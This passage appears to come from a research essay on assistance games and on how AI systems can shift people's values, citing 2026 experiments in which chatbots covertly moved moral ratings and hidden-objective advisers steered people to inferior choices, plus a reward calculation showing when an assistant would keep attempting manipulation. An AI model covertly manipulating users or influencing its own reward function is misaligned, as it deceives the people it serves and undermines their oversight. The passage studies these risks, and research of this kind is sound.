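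Other recent work mostly sets the difficulty aside or moves it elsewhere. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets a person's preferences change from round to round, but the sequence is fixed before the game begins, so the assistant can't affect them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) recommends continually updating an agent's reward function to correct a badly specified one. That may well be safer than keeping a bad reward function permanently, but it also lets the agent influence which reward function it ends up with, as when the child chooses which parent to ask. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) looks at changing values across a whole population rather than in a single user.

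### How easily do people's values move?

In the persuasion example, everything depends on q, and recent experiments give some idea of how open people are to influence of this kind.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale and then discuss some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot was secretly trying to raise their low ratings and lower their high ones. Among the 26 people with low ratings to raise, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. High ratings fell from about 7.5 to 7.0 and were 6.8 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which suggests that they hadn't noticed what it was doing.

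Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people rate a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this out as the explanation, but their sample was small and young, and a larger study would be more convincing.

Influence can be unintentional. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any value. Others read a fixed AI-written text. Those who had a conversation then gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task.

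Neither experiment turned someone who wanted B into someone who wanted A. A person who judges nepotism slightly less harshly, or who thinks a little more about their career for ten minutes, still has roughly the values they started with. So q may be far from negligible for small or temporary shifts but tiny for a complete change of values. But an assistant may not need to change people's values completely to influence what they choose. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment in which advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of people choosing an inferior option five- to eightfold, while people still rated them as helpful.

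How well persuasion works is also a separate question from how often a model attempts it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures the two separately, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. According to *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, a study of 10,101 people found that how often a model tries to manipulate doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds. In the persuasion example, deducting fewer points for each attempt can make the assistant try more often without making it more persuasive. If an attempt loses it 0.001 points instead of 0.5, it should try even when it expects to fail 9,998 times out of 10,000, and nearly all its users would face attempts that achieve nothing.
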